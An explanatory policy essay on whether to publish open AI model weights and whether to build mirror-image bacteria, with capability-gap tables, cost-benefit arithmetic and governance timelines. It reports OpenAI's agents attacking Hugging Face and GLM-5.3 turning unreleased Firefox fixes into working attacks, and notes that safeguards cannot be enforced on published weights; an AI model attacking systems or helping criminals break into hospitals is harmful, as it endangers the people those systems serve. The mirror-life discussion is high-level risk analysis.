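People disagree about whether releasing a model's weights helps attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week the way criminal groups can.

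Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, describes an October 2026 test that supports Papadatos's worry. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Delangue and Papadatos can both be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can respond within hours and most hospitals don't.

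### How much time restraint buys

If a leading developer keeps its weights private, the public will still get an equally capable open model when some other company publishes one. Researchers have estimated how far the best open models are behind the best closed ones:

| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
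| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

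To see what these months are worth, suppose a developer could publish a model that would give users benefits worth 2 units a month. It would also let criminals do harm worth 5 units a month until defenders have repaired their weakest systems, which will take 12 months. The developer can withhold the model, but only until a rival publishes one just as good.

| A rival publishes an equal model after | Harm avoided by withholding | Benefits lost | Net gain |
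|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 months | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| 12 months or more | 60 | 24 | 36 |

Withholding is worthwhile in every row, but with a gap of 4 months the developer achieves only a third of what all developers could achieve by waiting together. If the benefits were worth more than 5 a month, the developer should publish at once. Nobody has measured the real monthly benefits and harms, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to publish.

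A company that isn't at the frontier gains less time by withholding its model's weights. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 and V4-Pro matched one from November 2025. So if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, the best remaining open model would have been only about three months behind it by this measure. Withholding a model gains no time if a better open one is already available.

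Each company also decides alone. As with the unilateralist's curse, the company most optimistic about the risks is likely to publish first, however careful the others are.

### The deadline falls on the defenders

A developer that withholds its weights can reconsider every month, so it has no latest decision date of its own, but the people who would be affected by publication do. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace its weakest computer systems, and open models match the best closed model 6 months after it appears. The hospital then has to start 6 months before the closed model appears, so waiting for proof that AI can break into its systems would leave it too little time.

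In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models lagged by 6 to 7 months, they would reach similar abilities by October or November, when a hospital that began its 12 months of work in April would be only about half finished. AISI cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open developers would match those jumps. But repairing weak systems is useful either way, so hospitals have little reason to wait for a more precise forecast.

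Governments could try to gain more time by restricting publication. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. An American law would take years to pass and wouldn't bind the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Both countries would probably have to adopt a limit for it to gain much more than half a year.

### Two releases

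OpenAI planned to publish an open model in the summer of 2025, then postponed it in July to run more safety tests. Its testers trained copies of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user could do after publication. The copies didn't reach the High level of OpenAI's safety framework in either subject. The testers also found that other open models were already nearly as capable in biology. After outside experts reviewed the method, OpenAI published the model as gpt-oss on 5 August 2025.

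This was a sensible test because it measured what other people could turn the model into, not just how it behaved on release. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring than the fixed threshold. If every developer is allowed to publish a model 10 percent more capable than the best open one, ten of these small steps will make open models about 2.6 times as capable. The benefits agency lost its caseworkers in the same way, one office at a time. A developer therefore needs a fixed threshold as well as a comparison.

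AISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Defenders can use such findings to decide what to prepare for, but findings that come after a release can't change the developer's decision.

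A developer that is unsure can learn more before committing. It can offer the model online for a year, or let selected researchers study the weights on its own computers. It can also wait until someone else has published an equally capable model, when its own release would add little risk. If every developer waited this way, however, open models would stop improving.

### Why scientists fear mirror-image bacteria

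Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses just one of them. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life.

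In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned against building a mirror-image bacterium. They explained that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and that the viruses that kill bacteria depend on those shapes too, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. They couldn't rule out that it would spread like an invasive species and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. New drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal, so the damage could be irreversible.

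The warning deserves extra attention because some of the scientists who issued it had wanted to build such organisms. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* notes that Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind. Most of the group at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger.

Still, they were extrapolating from knowledge of separate molecules and ordinary bacteria. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have suggested that the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells.

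### Why waiting is cheap here

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond satisfying scientific curiosity. The main practical benefit would be producing mirror-image molecules, which last longer in the body and could make good medicines. But chemists can already make these molecules without the bacteria, and WHO expects that better methods could supply enough of them.

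Suppose mirror bacteria would save $10 billion in manufacturing costs, and a disaster would cost $100 trillion, which is a little less than the world produces in a year. Building them would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was below:

10 billion / (10 billion + 100 trillion) = about 1 in 10,000

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent should therefore both refuse. Even if the benefits were 100 times larger, the break-even chance of disaster would be about 1 percent. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a ten-year delay would cost about $2.6 billion of the original $10 billion in benefits, while a 1 percent chance of disaster would cost $1 trillion on average.

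Never building the bacteria is better than building them now, even if nobody learns anything more, so this argument doesn't depend on option value. Waiting also preserves the option to build them later if the fears turn out to be wrong.

Scientists can learn some of what they need without building anything dangerous, for example by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. But in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an organiser of a Singapore conference on the subject points out that some risks, such as mirror bacteria outcompeting ordinary ones, can't be confirmed without creating the organism. The evidence needed to go ahead might therefore never arrive, but this isn't a serious drawback because the bacteria don't offer a great deal.

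Even a small trial in a sealed laboratory would be a commitment. Laboratories have accidents, and Adamala and colleagues argue that other teams could copy the methods without the safeguards. As with published weights, the knowledge would be hard to take back.

### Where to draw the line

People in this debate generally want work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since the molecules can't reproduce. Doctors already use more than 20 medicines that contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The harder question is how close to a mirror organism researchers should be allowed to get.

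| Proposed limit | What it would cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No research that aims to create a mirror organism | Almost nothing | Other research could still bring the goal closer |
| Also no complete mirror genome or complete set of mirror proteins | Little, since most medical uses need far less | Rules would have to define "complete" |
| Also no mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins | Possibly a cheaper way to make mirror-image medicines | Scientists disagree about whether the danger is close enough to justify the loss |

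Adamala and colleagues proposed the limits in the first two rows and wanted funders to refuse support for any attempt to build mirror bacteria. According to WHO, some scientists also consider the mirror ribosome a red line.

Others have resisted tighter limits. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a September 2025 commentary in *Nature* in which Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, defended continuing that research. His position is compatible with the case against mirror bacteria, but it conflicts with a limit set early enough to stop useful chemistry.

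People also disagree about whether rules can develop along with the science. University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting where more than 125 people discussed how safety rules and public debate might keep pace with the research, rather than whether anyone should ever do it. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) are much less hopeful about adjusting the rules later, arguing that there are few reliable warning signs and that the first successful experiment might make containment impossible.

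Kalra and colleagues are right that nobody should wait for a mirror organism to exist before acting. Earlier signs can still be useful for tightening the rules on research that laboratories do openly. The Singapore organiser suggests closer scrutiny as researchers begin to combine capabilities that could lead to a mirror organism. Closer scrutiny would do little about a secret project or an organism that had already escaped. At an American workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants asked which tools could even detect mirror cells.

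### What funders and governments have decided

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects related to mirror life. The projects' stated aim, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025), was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

Scientists changed course quickly after the warning. At a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined a call not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two people who helped write the original warning said in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped.

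Official bodies followed more slowly. In its March 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international action, such as a global forum, to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee supported a worldwide moratorium. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, classing this work as dangerous research in a footnote to a wider policy.

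The American ban has gaps. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous research that others pay for, but the policy only encourages companies without federal money to follow similar rules. According to another footnote, stopping this kind of research nationwide would take a new law. There is no binding international ban.

### How long governments have

According to the 2024 warning, mirror bacteria might become possible in 10 to 30 years, or between about 2034 and 2054. The time governments need to act depends on the measure. President Trump ordered the new American research policy in May 2025, and agencies have until January 2027 to explain how they will apply it, so a funding ban can take nearly two years. The table uses assumed times of four years for a law and twelve for a treaty with inspections, as in the earlier AI example.

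| Measure | Latest start if mirror bacteria are possible in 2034 | In 2044 | In 2054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding ban | 2032 | 2042 | 2052 |
| National law | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Treaty with inspections | 2022 | 2032 | 2042 |

A treaty can no longer be ready by the earliest date, which is a good reason to start on one now. Kalra and colleagues similarly advise governments to work on laws, treaties and other slow measures at the same time.

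Rivalry is a smaller problem with mirror bacteria than with AI, at least for now. In the two-developer example, the company that deployed first took the whole market. A country that built mirror bacteria first would gain very little and face the same danger as everyone else. But someone might not believe the warnings, or think the bacteria would make a controllable weapon. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others are trying.

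The chance that someone builds mirror bacteria depends heavily on how many laboratories are able to. Suppose each capable laboratory has a 1 percent chance per year of deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 18 percent with two laboratories and 63 percent with ten. The UN board warns that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, which would bring it within reach of more people.

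### Where the answers were clear and where they needed judgement

The two cases differ mainly in what one actor can achieve by waiting. A funder that refuses to pay for mirror bacteria can help delay them for years, because few groups could attempt the work and nobody is known to be trying. A developer that withholds its weights may delay an equally capable open model by only a few months.

The case against building mirror bacteria holds across a wide range of assumptions about the risks and benefits. But deciding how much useful chemistry to give up for a wider margin of safety takes judgement. A ban on mirror ribosomes might prevent a disaster or needlessly deprive patients of good medicines, and we can't tell which from calculations based on invented figures.

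Whether to release a model's weights is clear only in extreme cases. A developer should usually publish a useful model that stays harmless even after determined people have tried to make it dangerous. It should withhold a model that would help criminals attack hospitals next month, if no equally capable model is public and the hospitals will use the delay to prepare. Most decisions fall between these cases and depend on estimates of harm, benefit and rivals' plans that informed people dispute.

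The two decisions also affect each other. Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that an AI model more powerful than any at the time could greatly shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria. Kz24.news reports that The Economist later proposed limits on AI systems that could help with such work. A company can enforce those limits on a model it runs as an online service, but not on copies of published weights. Publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model could therefore bring forward every date in the treaty table, and nobody could reverse this by withdrawing the model.
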